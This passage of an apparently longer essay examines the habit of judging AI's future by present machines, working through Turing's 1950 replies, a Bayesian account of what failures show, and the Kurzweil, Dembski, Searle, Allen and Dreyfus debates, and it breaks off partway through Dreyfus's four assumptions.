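# Judging AI's future by the machines of today

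## What it means to judge AI by the machines we have

People who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) usually start from the machines they know. Some conclude that machines will never do what none does today, or at least not for a very long time. The British mathematician Alan Turing gave an early description of this habit, when few digital computers existed. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. He then answered nine objections to the idea that a machine could do well at it.

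Turing called one group of objections "arguments from various disabilities". The objector grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far, but insists that nobody will ever make one do X. The examples of X that Turing collected included being kind or funny, knowing right from wrong, making mistakes, learning from experience, using words properly, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing "something really new".

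Turing remarked that people who said such things usually offered no support for them. He suspected that they were relying on induction, which means drawing a general rule from observed cases. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime. They are ugly, each serves one narrow purpose, and each is useless as soon as the purpose changes a little, so the person decides that machines are like that by nature. Turing compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

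In steps, the reasoning runs like this:

1. No machine that anyone has built so far can do X.
2. The machines built so far are a fair sample of all the machines that people will ever build.
3. Therefore no machine will ever do X.

The argument from present machines is that because existing machines cannot do something, future machines never will. In a milder version, they will not do it for decades. The first premise, that existing machines cannot do it, is often true, and a careful critic may have tested it. The trouble is in the second premise, that future machines will share the limits of existing ones.

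Turing had a specific reason to doubt that the machines of 1950 showed what later machines could do. Most machines that people had seen could store almost nothing, and he thought that many of their limitations came from this. He took the complaint that machines show little variety of behaviour to be just a complaint about storage. The computer at Manchester held about 165,000 binary digits, and he guessed that a machine would need no more than a billion, some six thousand times as many, to play the imitation game well. If existing machines all lack storage, and engineers are about to provide it, those machines are a poor guide to future ones. He could also point out that the same reasoning had failed a few years earlier, when people who heard what digital computers could do, but not how they worked, tended not to believe it.

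The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives much the same reading of the passage and the same reason for caution, which is that even recent computers have had limited storage and speed. It also leaves room for debate about how many items on the list, such as using words properly and learning from experience, computers have since managed.

The argument still has some value. Turing's own example of induction was a burnt child who avoids the fire, and the child is right to avoid it. Forecasts of next month's machines based on this month's will often be right too. The argument is much stronger if the critic can name the cause of the failure and give a reason to think the cause will last. Turing's reply only removes a reason to doubt his view. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" to support it.

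The opposite error is the first-step fallacy, which treats an early success as proof that continuing in the same way will reach the goal. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, repeats an old comparison of this to counting a monkey's climb up a tree as progress towards the moon.

### Which machines a claim covers

Someone who times a kitchen kettle and finds that it takes four minutes to boil a litre of water knows that this kettle cannot do it in one minute. Arithmetic supports a broader conclusion about any kettle that plugs into a British wall socket. The socket supplies about 3 kilowatts, and bringing a litre of tap water to the boil takes about 335 kilojoules, so no such kettle can do it in much less than two minutes. Physics supports the broadest conclusion, that no kettle can boil water without taking energy from somewhere.

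So "it can't be done" may mean that this machine can't do it, that this kind of machine can't, or that no machine can. Timing one kettle with a stopwatch supports only the claim about that kettle. The claim about plug-in kettles has to rest on something they all have in common, and an engineer can still get around that limit by building a different kind of kettle, such as one with a bigger heater wired into a heavier circuit. The claim about all kettles has to rest on a law of nature.

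An in-principle argument about AI is an argument that no machine of a certain kind could ever do something, however much anyone improved it. Test scores alone cannot establish that. Yet critics easily slide from a claim about existing machines to a claim about all possible ones, and sometimes their readers do it for them. In the nineteenth century, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Her remark became a standard objection to thinking machines in general. Turing agreed with Douglas Hartree's narrower reading, that nothing about the machines people had built or planned at the time suggested that they could think for themselves or learn. Turing added that, with enough storage and speed and the right program, Babbage's engine could imitate any other digital computer.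 So if any digital computer can originate something, a big enough Analytical Engine could too, and Lovelace had no evidence either way about whether one could.

Defenders of AI make the opposite mistake when they infer from what some machine could do that the machine in front of them is about to do it. Turing avoided this by asking "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well" at his game, and he said explicitly that he was not asking about the computers then available. A yes to his question would not show that any computer now on sale could do well at the game.

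The most serious in-principle argument Turing faced came from mathematical logic, and he had proved part of the mathematics himself. For any given digital computer, even one with unlimited storage, there are yes-or-no questions that it will either answer wrongly or never answer. Some people took this as proof that the human mind can do what no machine can. Turing replied that nobody had shown that people are free of similar limits. He added that a question that defeats one machine may be easy for another, so a person who finds a question that a machine fails has beaten only that machine. The theorem shows that every machine fails some question, but the objection needs something closer to a single question that every machine fails.

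### Whether, when and how much

A second confusion is between three things a forecast can be about: whether something can happen, when it will happen, and how much it will change. Suppose a family is arguing about whether their daughter will drive. She may be able to learn, but when she passes the test also depends on lessons, money and the waiting list. If the bus stops outside the door and insurance costs more than she earns, a licence may hardly change her life. A parent who is sure that she can learn has not answered the other two questions.

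People ask whether an AI capability is possible, when it will arrive and how much it will change. Turing's 1950 forecast addressed the first two questions. He wrote that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. If a machine had first managed this in 2020, he would have been right about the possibility but wrong about the date by twenty years. Working out how the machine affected wages would still require separate evidence.

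Capability is what a system can do when someone tests it, regardless of how widely people use it. Impact is what AI changes in work, output, institutions or safety once people use it. The two can differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests and usefulness in practice. In one study it covers, an AI system wrote code that worked, but people still had to put considerable effort into documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In another, software developers believed that AI was making them faster, but it slowed the experienced ones down by 19 per cent on complex tasks. The systems in both studies are old, and the gap may well have narrowed, but test scores still measure capability rather than impact.

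The same survey also shows how quickly claims about what AI can do can go out of date. It appeared in February 2026, drew on evidence from before December 2025, and listed things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do. One was solving mathematical and scientific problems that require novel insight. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed in November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof by working with Claude, the company's AI model. He released it as 17 million lines that a computer can check, and independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs.

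This does not make the February list false. The list described the systems of late 2025, and the proof came from a later one. The mistake would have been to use the list as a guide to 2027. (The proof also bears on the last item in Turing's collection, "do something really new". However one divides the credit between Alpöge and Claude, nobody had the proof before.)

If a list of present failures is a bad forecast, forecasters need another method, and three are common. The first is to extrapolate a trend by extending a measured rate of change into the future, which treats today's machine as the latest point in the trend rather than its limit. The second is to estimate what a task demands, as Turing did with his billion digits of storage, and then judge how far present methods are from supplying it. The third is to ask experts, combining dates or probabilities from people who know the field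 or have a good record as forecasters.

### Programs that people write and programs that people train

Much of the recent dispute concerns a type of program that did not exist in 1950, although Turing came fairly close to describing it. In the early decades of computing, programmers generally had to know how to do a task themselves and then write out the steps for the machine. To make a computer handle English, for example, they wrote rules of grammar and lists of word meanings. Turing estimated how long it would take to program a machine to play his imitation game. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work had to be thrown away. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a much simpler program, something like a child's mind, and teaching it.

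A large language model is a taught program. Its core is a neural network, which consists of many simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In the first stage of training, the developers feed the network text such as "she put the kettle on and made a cup of", and the network guesses the next word. The training procedure compares the guess with the actual next word and adjusts the connections slightly to make that word more likely next time. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Grammar, facts and methods of calculation all help with guessing the next word, so the network picks up a good deal of each, though no programmer put them there.

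In a second stage, developers train the model to answer questions and carry out tasks. They reward outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that pass a computer's checks. Many newer models also write intermediate steps before answering. Developers can add software that lets the model browse the web or use other tools, and they call the combination an agent.

Someone who doubted a hand-written program could read its rules and point to what the programmer had left out, but a language model has no such rules to read. Turing expected that the teacher of any machine that learns would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". People therefore find out what a language model can do mostly by trying it. A failed trial is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may succeed when the question is put differently. For example, according to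 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

A passed test can also mislead. The model's training data may have included the questions, and a high score would then partly measure memory.

It is also harder to say where one kind of machine ends and the next begins. A language model that gets long multiplications wrong may get them right with a calculator attached. Someone who has argued that language models will never do arithmetic reliably has a reason to say that the combination is no longer a language model, while someone who sells language models has a reason to say that it is. There may be no fact that settles the question, so a claim about what "this kind of machine" cannot do is worth testing only if the person making it has said beforehand which machines count.

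### The cases

The next nine cases date from 1957 to 2026. In each, someone forecast AI's future from the machines then known, or refused to, and left a record specific enough to dispute. The cases include enthusiasts who thought a first success meant the goal was near, as well as critics who mistook a temporary limit for a permanent one. Including only mistaken critics would make the sample as unfair as Turing's thousands of machines.

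The earlier cases are largely about whether machines could do certain things at all. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil objected that his critics Michael Denton, William Dembski and John Searle were assuming their conclusion by arguing from existing machines. Decades earlier, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked the promises of the first AI researchers, with better reason than his opponents acknowledged. The next cases are tests that language models failed and later passed.

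Timing matters most in the forecasts about mathematics, the length of tasks that AI can complete, and the computing power of the human brain as a starting point for prediction. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity is about impact, as is much of the disagreement between "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that predicts AI will change society slowly, and "AI 2027", a scenario in which the change is very fast. The last case is about governments, which have to decide whether to write their rules for the AI systems they can inspect now or for the future systems they have been told to expect.

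## Kurzweil's objection to Denton, Dembski and Searle

In 1999 the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had spent much of his career on speech recognition, published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He predicted that computers would reach human intelligence by 2029 and then go far beyond it, and that people would eventually move their own minds onto computers. The computer scientist Bill Joy found this frightening. Other readers found it absurd, and in 2002 the Discovery Institute, a think tank in Seattle, published some of their criticisms together with Kurzweil's replies in a book, *Are We Spiritual Machines?*

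The contributors included the biologist Michael Denton, the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski and the philosopher John Searle. Dembski was a leading advocate of intelligent design, the claim that living things show the work of a designer and that natural selection cannot explain them. Biologists overwhelmingly reject that claim, but most of what he and Denton wrote about machines does not depend on it.

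Kurzweil accused all three of assuming their conclusion. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he made the same accusation against another critic, Jaron Lanier, in nearly the same words. The charge fits Denton fairly well, Dembski in part, and Searle hardly at all.

### What the critics thought machines lacked

Denton, who worked at the University of Otago in New Zealand, argued that organisms differ fundamentally from machines. An engineer can design and test a gear before fitting it into a watch, and the gear stays the same throughout. Denton described organisms as self-organising, self-replicating and holistic, meaning that their parts shape one another and exist only within the whole. He therefore thought that nobody could specify an organism one piece at a time, and concluded that "organisms and machines belong to different categories of being".

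Dembski's chapter was a shortened version of an essay he had published three years earlier, First Things' *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (1999). He argued mostly from a definition:

1. A machine is a system of physical parts, and what the parts do is all there is to it.
2. Anyone can therefore swap a part for an identical one without changing the machine.
3. It follows that a machine's past does not matter. If an exact copy came off the production line this morning, the copy and the original are the same machine.
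4. A person's past does matter, so a person is not a machine.

To illustrate the last step, Dembski imagined an axe murderer whose brain, through some accident just before death, takes on the state of Mother Teresa's. If the man is only a machine, his past should not affect how we judge him, but Dembski thought it plainly should. His definition of a machine covered organisms as well as computers, so people would be machines too if they consisted only of matter.

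He also wrote that computers are "neat and precise" and deterministic, so the same starting state always leads to the same result. In his view, they only retrieve items from storage or fail to, and do not remember or forget anything.

Later in the essay, Dembski turned from definitions to evidence. He wrote that computers could play chess but could not handle decisions that required common sense. In his example, a man walks into a bar and asks for a glass of water, the bartender pulls out a gun and shouts at him to leave, and the man says thank you and goes. People see that the man had hiccups and that the fright cured them, but computers "haven't a clue". Dembski called finding the right frame of reference the frame problem. (Logicians usually use the term more narrowly, for the problem of telling a program what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything in the world.) Researchers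 might ask for more time and money, but he saw no good reason to believe that they would ever solve it.

### "Today's limited machines"

Kurzweil replied that Dembski was describing "today's limited machines" and assuming that their limits were inherent. He compared this to arguing that because machines are less capable than people now, they always will be. He made a similar point about design in response to Denton, agreeing that most machines were modular but saying this did not mean they had to be.

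Kurzweil also thought that Dembski had an outdated idea of what a machine is. That idea fit nineteenth-century automata, which had at most a few thousand parts and behaved predictably. Kurzweil granted that it also largely fit the computers of his own day, which had billions of parts, but he denied that it had to fit a machine with as many interacting parts as a human brain.

On some points, Kurzweil could rely on machines that already existed. Programs already used random numbers. Engineers, including him, were using genetic algorithms, in which a computer makes many random variations of a design, keeps the ones that score best and repeats the process with those. The resulting designs often worked well and had no tidy modules. So "neat", "modular" and "predictable" were already doubtful descriptions of machines in 2002, and even more doubtful as descriptions of all future machines.

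Kurzweil's answer about history is weaker. He wrote that having no history was just another feature of simple machines, and that the machines of the 2030s would have histories, emotions and aspirations. But nothing in Dembski's four steps depends on how simple the machine is. If a machine with a million billion parts were copied exactly, the original's past would still be irrelevant by Dembski's reasoning. Kurzweil would have done better to attack the contrast with people. An exact physical copy of a woman would have her memories, habits and scars, and a materialist can say that nothing more of her past exists inside her. Building a more complicated computer will not settle whether that is right, because it is a question about people.

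Kurzweil also had his own forecast to defend. In ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), an online discussion that a society for the study of complexity and design held that July, someone asked him where motivation came in. He answered that motivation, intuition and creativity come with a certain complexity and depth of organisation, and added, "We don't yet have machines of that complexity, but we will." He may be right, but finding a flaw in a critic's argument that machines will never have these qualities does not support his forecast.

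In the same discussion, Kurzweil predicted that programs built on hand-written expert rules would never reach the suppleness of human intelligence. He based this on more than their record so far. Connections between neurons take about five milliseconds to reset, so a brain has no time to work through long chains of rules during a conversation. It must use a vast number of connections at once instead, and he thought machines would have to do the same. One can dispute the step from brains to machines, but Kurzweil limited his prediction to one kind of machine and gave a cause for its limits.

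### Dembski's rejoinder

Dembski, in *The Primacy of the First Person*, protested that Kurzweil had misread him. When he called materialism predictable, he meant that a materialist can predict which kinds of question and answer are allowed. If only matter exists, the brain has to explain the mind. He knew that complex material systems can behave in unexpected ways, and cited Denton's proteins as an example. His argument did not depend on machines being modular. He and Kurzweil disagreed over whether a purely material system, and a computation in particular, could be a mind.

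This correction is fair, and it makes the remark about nineteenth-century automata much weaker. Dembski then set out Kurzweil's case in seven steps: (1) material evolution produced human minds; (2) it did so by natural selection; (3) computers can imitate natural selection; (4) computers will soon match the brain's complexity; (5) once suitably programmed, they will therefore surpass people; (6) suitable programming means finding the right patterns; and (7) neural networks and simulated evolution will find these patterns, including those for consciousness.

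He rejected the first two steps on grounds of intelligent design. He argued against the third step that simulated evolution works only when an intelligent engineer has chosen a good way to score the results. He quoted Geoffrey Miller, who had written that engineers must build their knowledge and common sense into a genetic algorithm for it to solve a hard problem. He thought counting neurons and connections, as in the fourth step, was too crude. Nobody knew how many chemical states at each connection a computer would have to represent, or whether it mattered that brains have no central clock.

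For the remaining steps he supposed, for the sake of argument, that engineers had a computer with a distinct state for every state of a brain. He denied that this match would give the computer a brain's abilities. Every spoken word can be matched to a written word, but the match doesn't explain how either communicates anything. He also objected that Kurzweil had explained the mind as patterns that interpret other patterns, which leaves nobody for whom the patterns mean something. A book informs only when someone reads it, and he thought a brain likewise needs a mind to make sense of it.

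Most of these arguments would apply to any computer in any century, but Dembski finished by reviewing what neural networks and simulated evolution had achieved by 2002. He credited them with pattern recognition software, new aeroplane wings, odd-looking antennas and world-class chess programs. (The chess example is wrong if he meant Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. It won by searching 200 million positions a second and scoring them with factors that its programmers had chosen.) He had not found that these methods could invent devices with many parts that must all be in place, solve the frame problem, understand language better than a three-year-old, or compose a Chopin prelude. He concluded that nothing he had "seen to date" led him to believe that intelligence comes down to complexity or computation.

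Dembski's phrase "to date" left him open to the objection he had just answered. What programs could do in 2002 is irrelevant if computation cannot amount to a mind in principle, and if their failures do count as evidence, later successes count against him. Strictly speaking, he did not infer "never" from "not yet", since he allowed that Kurzweil's forecast might come true, in which case he would be "terribly disappointed". But when asked a year later in Evangelicals Now's *Creation questions* (2003) whether the age of spiritual machines would ever come, he called it "a pipe dream".

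By the end of 2026 his four items have fared like this:

- **Language.** Machines have passed the three-year-old by a wide margin. Large language models summarise contracts, translate novels and argue about philosophy, and they are neural networks, one of the two methods he had found wanting.
- **The frame problem, in his sense.** Current models explain the hiccups story easily. Since it is an old riddle and they have probably read it many times, that alone shows little, but they also cope with new stories that turn on something unstated. They still lose track of what matters in some long, untidy tasks, so "solved" would be too strong.
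- **A Chopin prelude.** Programs write piano music in Chopin's style on request. In fact this item was shaky in 2002, because the composer David Cope had written a program in the 1990s that produced passable imitations of Chopin's mazurkas. Cope's program recombined pieces of existing scores, and Dembski had asked for composition "from scratch", but he did not say how anyone should tell the difference.
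- **Devices with many necessary parts.** Much depends on what counts as a device. AI agents write large programs that stop working if one component is missing. If Dembski meant physical inventions, the case is less clear.

The point about common sense also looks weaker now. Engineers did not have to write their common sense into the score a language model is trained to improve, because the model picks it up while learning to predict text. Dembski could reply that people wrote the text, so human intelligence still went into the model. He could also say that the models do not really understand the language they handle so well. Both replies are worth taking seriously, but the second means abandoning the list, because no result on a language test could then count as evidence for or against him.

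### Protein folding

The disagreement over proteins had the clearest outcome of any in the book. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and a gene determines their order. In the cell, the chain folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and much of what the protein does depends on that shape. Biologists had long been able to read the order, but working out the shape from it was much harder because every part of the chain can pull on parts far away.

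Denton argued that living things are holistic in a way that machines are not. As evidence, he pointed out that scientists could not predict how a protein with only a hundred components would fold, even from the most exhaustive analysis of its sequence. Kurzweil agreed that nobody could do this yet, but replied that not having achieved a technical feat is a poor argument that nobody ever will. He also reported that Denton had conceded in conversation that the problem would eventually be solved, and had guessed that a solution was perhaps ten years away.

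Kurzweil thought the main obstacle was computing power. Simulating the forces between the atoms would take an enormous number of calculations, and he expected Blue Gene, a supercomputer IBM planned for 2005, to be fast enough. He later put the requirement at around a hundred trillion calculations per second. By late 2004 IBM had a version of Blue Gene that managed seventy trillion, so the hardware arrived roughly on time, but there was still no general way to predict protein structures.

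That took until 2020, when AlphaFold 2, a neural network from the AI company DeepMind, predicted structures in a blind contest with accuracy close to that of laboratory measurements. DeepMind trained it on structures that experimenters had worked out over several decades, and it also compared each protein with related ones from other species. It did not simulate the forces on each atom as the chain folds.

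Denton had described the problem well. AlphaFold 2 relates every position in the chain to every other, much as one would expect if the parts depend on the whole. But machines can evidently handle that kind of dependence, so he was wrong to treat it as a boundary between machines and organisms. His guess of a decade was about eight years too short.

Kurzweil was right that people would solve protein folding with computers, and right, against Denton, that holism was no obstacle. His date was fifteen years early. He had picked the wrong bottleneck, which is a little surprising because he spent much of the book recommending methods that learn from examples over methods that calculate everything step by step. The solution came from one of those learning methods rather than from the supercomputer he pointed to. It also left part of his original task undone, since AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's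 final shape but not how the chain folds into it.

### How much a failure shows

Kurzweil's principle is that a present failure is not a strong argument for permanent impossibility. The argument's strength depends mainly on how hard people have tried.

Suppose there are 200 feats that no machine has yet performed, of which 100 are possible for some machine and 100 are not. Before looking at any evidence, we give each feat a 50 per cent chance of being possible. Now suppose people make a few half-hearted attempts at every feat, and these fail for 90 per cent of the possible ones. That leaves 90 possible feats undone, along with all 100 impossible ones. Since 90 is 47 per cent of 190, these failures should lower our estimate only from 50 to 47 per cent.

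Now suppose people have worked on the feats for decades, with good methods and plenty of money, so that a possible feat would have only a 20 per cent chance of still being undone. Then 20 of the 120 undone feats are possible, or 17 per cent. The same observation, "no machine can do this", is now fairly strong evidence that a feat is impossible.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. If *p* is the probability at the start that the feat is possible, and *f* is the chance that it would still be undone if it were possible, then after a failure the probability is

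*pf* / (*pf* + 1 − *p*).

The starting point matters as well:

| Probability at the start | After little effort (*f* = 90%) | After great effort (*f* = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 47% | 17% |
| 90% | 89% | 64% |

These inputs are invented, and in practice people disagree about both. With protein folding, for example, there was an excellent reason to start high. Proteins fold by themselves all the time, and experiments in the 1960s had shown that some will return to their proper shape in a test tube after a chemist has unravelled them, so the information had to be in the chain and its surroundings. By 2002 scientists had worked on the problem for decades, and someone using the right-hand column might have become pessimistic. Someone who started at 90 per cent would still have given better than even odds after those decades of failure.

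Kurzweil reasoned in the same way that since brains think and are made of matter, some arrangement of matter can think. Dembski denied that matter was doing the thinking, so he had no reason to start with a high estimate of the chance that a machine could think. Two people who agreed exactly about the programs of 2002 could therefore make very different forecasts, and more examples of failure would have done little to reduce their disagreement.

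Effort is also easy to overestimate. When Dembski wrote his list, researchers had been trying to get computers to use language for about fifty years, but for most of that time they were writing rules by hand, and none of them had a computer that could have trained a modern language model. Their failures were good evidence about hand-written rules on small computers but much weaker evidence about neural networks, just as people could learn little about computers from Turing's thousands of single-purpose machines.

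A machine that succeeds at a task raises the probability that machines can do it to 100 per cent, but no failure can lower that probability to zero. People who say "never" are therefore at a permanent disadvantage, which can make their opponents look wiser than they are. Anyone who predicts that machines will eventually do everything will be right a good number of times and can always ask for more time on the rest.

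### Searle's argument from principle

In his April 1999 review of Kurzweil's book for The New York Review of Books, Searle assumed for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted. He thought these successes would be "irrelevant" to whether the computers were conscious or understood anything, so his argument did not rely on computers' failures.

Searle's main argument was the Chinese Room, which he had first published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book and boxes of Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows rules for matching shapes to pass back good answers, without understanding any of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it too only manipulates symbols by their form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*,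 he meant to show that digital computers cannot understand language or think "now or in the future".

Searle's argument in the review has little to do with the state of technology. Kurzweil had pointed out that some newer computers used neural networks instead of handling symbols by rule. Searle replied that a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a neural network can, so the change made no difference to his argument. The move to neural networks later transformed what computers could do with language, but anyone who accepted his reasoning in 1999 can still accept it.

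In letters that The New York Review of Books printed the following month, Kurzweil accused Searle of circularity. By saying that the man in the room "is just a computer", Kurzweil argued, Searle had already assumed his conclusion that the computer does not understand. Searle answered that the man does in fact not understand Chinese, and that following the program would never teach him. He did not claim that only living brains could be conscious. An artificial brain with a different chemistry might be, if it had the same power to cause consciousness.

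Kurzweil had a better reply in the same letter. He wrote that the man is only one component and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, program and notes, just as a person can understand English though none of her neurons do. Searle disagreed because he thought the whole system had no more access to what the symbols mean than the man has. Philosophers are still arguing about this. The dispute is about what understanding consists of, so saying that present machines are limited does not help either side.

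### Paul Allen's argument about pace

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published an article against Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity" around 2045, a point at which machines improve so fast that nobody can predict what follows. They allowed that it might one day occur but expected it to be "a very long time coming", in a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, a page of online notes.

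AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought scientists would not understand the brain in that detail by 2045 unless brain science sped up enormously. They expected it to slow down instead, because the more scientists learn about a complicated system, the harder the next step becomes, an effect they called the "complexity brake".

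Allen and Greaves would have agreed that today's machines are not tomorrow's, so pointing this out doesn't answer their argument. Kurzweil complained in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, which he had written to answer just such critics. The journalist Daniel Honan reported that Kurzweil also attributed experts' tendency to be cautious about their own fields to "scientist's pessimism". Researchers, he said, are so busy with the next set of problems that their eyes glaze over when someone describes the technology ten generations on. This may well be true of many researchers, but explaining why critics are cautious doesn't address the complexity brake.

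A better answer was that building the machines might not require that understanding. Cannon (2011) made this point in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, within days of the article, though he was thinking of scanning and simulating systems that nobody understands. Large language models have since borne out the general idea in a different way. Their developers took very little from brain science beyond the loose idea of a network of neurons, and they still cannot explain much of what happens inside the models.

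Kurzweil and Allen disagreed about how fast scientists would come to understand the brain, but both wrongly assumed that understanding it was the main route to intelligent machines. In his letter about Searle's review, Kurzweil had described the reverse engineering of the human brain as his "primary thesis", and in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) he called it a grand project comparable to reading the human genome. Allen's conclusion about 2045 could still turn out to be correct, but it now needs another argument.

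Kurzweil's objection does not give a date either. If machines cannot do something yet, they might still do it next year, in 2045 or in 2300. He got his own dates by extending trends in computing, and those dates need their own evidence.

Allen illustrated how brittle AI was with a program that could not infer that a tightrope walker must have an excellent sense of balance. One reader, commenting on the article in *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, suspected that by the time a machine could make that inference, human-level AI would not be far off. Language models have been able to make it for several years, but whether the reader was right about human-level AI depends on how long a period "not far off" means.

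## Dreyfus and the predictions of early AI

On 14 November 1957, at the banquet of an operations research conference in Pittsburgh, Herbert Simon said that there were now "machines that think, that learn and that create". He was speaking for himself and Allen Newell. The two had worked with their colleague J. C. Shaw to write the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work of formal logic. The published speech, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years, of which only the one about chess has a clear date of fulfilment.

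| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it | Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, though his title was not at stake |
| A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 at the earliest, when a program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem about sixty years old; beyond dispute by 2026 |
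| A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value | No clear date, since nobody said which critics or how many |
| Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs | Never, taken literally, though many psychologists began to describe the mind in computer terms |

The chess prediction was off by thirty years. According to AGIRecord, an online record of AI predictions, the best programs of 1968 were still well below master level. Simon also said that "in a visible future" computers would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. According to Conversable Economist's blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), we were still some distance from that. We are much closer now, but seventy years is longer than "a visible future" suggests.

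Simon and Newell extrapolated from programs they had built themselves. In 1958 they and Shaw wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving power they needed. One of those programs played chess, and they admitted they had not finished debugging it. In October 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves.

### Early success and then trouble

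That defeat became famous because Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote about it. The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, had hired him to evaluate its AI work, which Newell and Simon led, according to Brey (2001). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared what researchers had promised with what their programs did. He usually found quick success on simple tasks, followed by optimism and then very little progress.

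Machine translation had gone worst. In 1954 Anthony Oettinger produced a mechanical dictionary that replaced Russian words with English ones. Over the next ten years, five US government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research, which mostly showed that grammar and meaning were harder to handle than expected.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked in the field, explained the difficulty with an example in which John is looking for his toy box and finds it "in the pen". English speakers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because they know roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out. He called the idea of supplying the computer with a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical", since the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite.

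The General Problem Solver succeeded the Logic Theorist. It measured the difference between the current position and the goal, then looked for a step that would reduce it. It could solve the puzzle of getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river without anyone being eaten. By 1962 Newell admitted that most of the problems of organising such programs remained unsolved. Meanwhile the logician Hao Wang had written a program that proved all 52 of the *Principia* theorems in under five minutes, without any of the human-like rules of thumb that Newell and Simon thought essential.

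Pattern recognition had no major early success. Programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and read hand-printed letters, but programmers had chosen the features that most of these programs looked for. Dreyfus found a 1957 promise that a device able to read a whole page at a glance would be available in about two years. In 1963, Oettinger still saw no versatile reading machine coming.

Events supported Dreyfus's view for a long time. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) noted that a National Academy of Sciences committee had found no useful machine translation in 1966 and no predictable prospect of any, and that Newell had given up on the General Problem Solver in 1967, the year the predictions were due to come true. The Lighthill report of 1973 was just as pessimistic, and researchers who wrote rules by hand continued to struggle for decades to give machines common sense.

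### The first-step fallacy

In a 2012 paper on the history of first-step fallacies, Dreyfus credited Bar-Hillel with the name. Bar-Hillel had seen his colleagues make the mistake. After they solved a large number of problems in their first year, many felt that a working translation system was close. But they had solved the easy problems first, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early collection of AI papers, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that, by this definition, a man who had climbed a tree would be on his way to the moon. Later versions of the comparison replaced the man with a monkey. Dreyfus also compared AI researchers to the alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. In 2012 he criticized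 people waiting for the singularity with a similar comparison, to climbing a hill in the hope of reaching the sky.

It is a fallacy to treat a method's early progress as evidence that it will reach the final goal, just as getting higher up a tree is no evidence that one can climb to the moon. But this objection is easy to overuse, because early progress is no evidence that the method will fall short, either. Showing that requires knowing where the method stops working.

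Two of Dreyfus's examples, chess and translation, turned out differently from each other. Deep Blue searched through possible moves largely as chess programs had done in the 1950s, but with much faster hardware and much better scoring, so the early chess programs had been a first step. In translation, bigger dictionaries and more grammar rules never produced good results, and the systems that finally translated well had learned from examples. In 1965 both fields showed early success followed by trouble, and nobody could have told from that alone which field's early methods would eventually succeed.

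### The four assumptions

Dreyfus wondered why researchers stayed so cheerful. In 1965 he blamed a single assumption, that all thinking consists of simple, separate steps. By 1972 he had four:

1. The biological assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer, with neurons as on-off switches. Dreyfus replied that neurons do fire in all-or-nothing pulses, but that the brain seemed to use things like the rate of the pulses, which varies continuously.
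2. The psychological assumption is that the mind follows a program, applying rules to pieces of information, often unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that people's reports of their own thinking never fully matched the steps of the programs. And if we can calculate a process, that doesn't make the process a calculation. Planets do not solve equations to stay in orbit.
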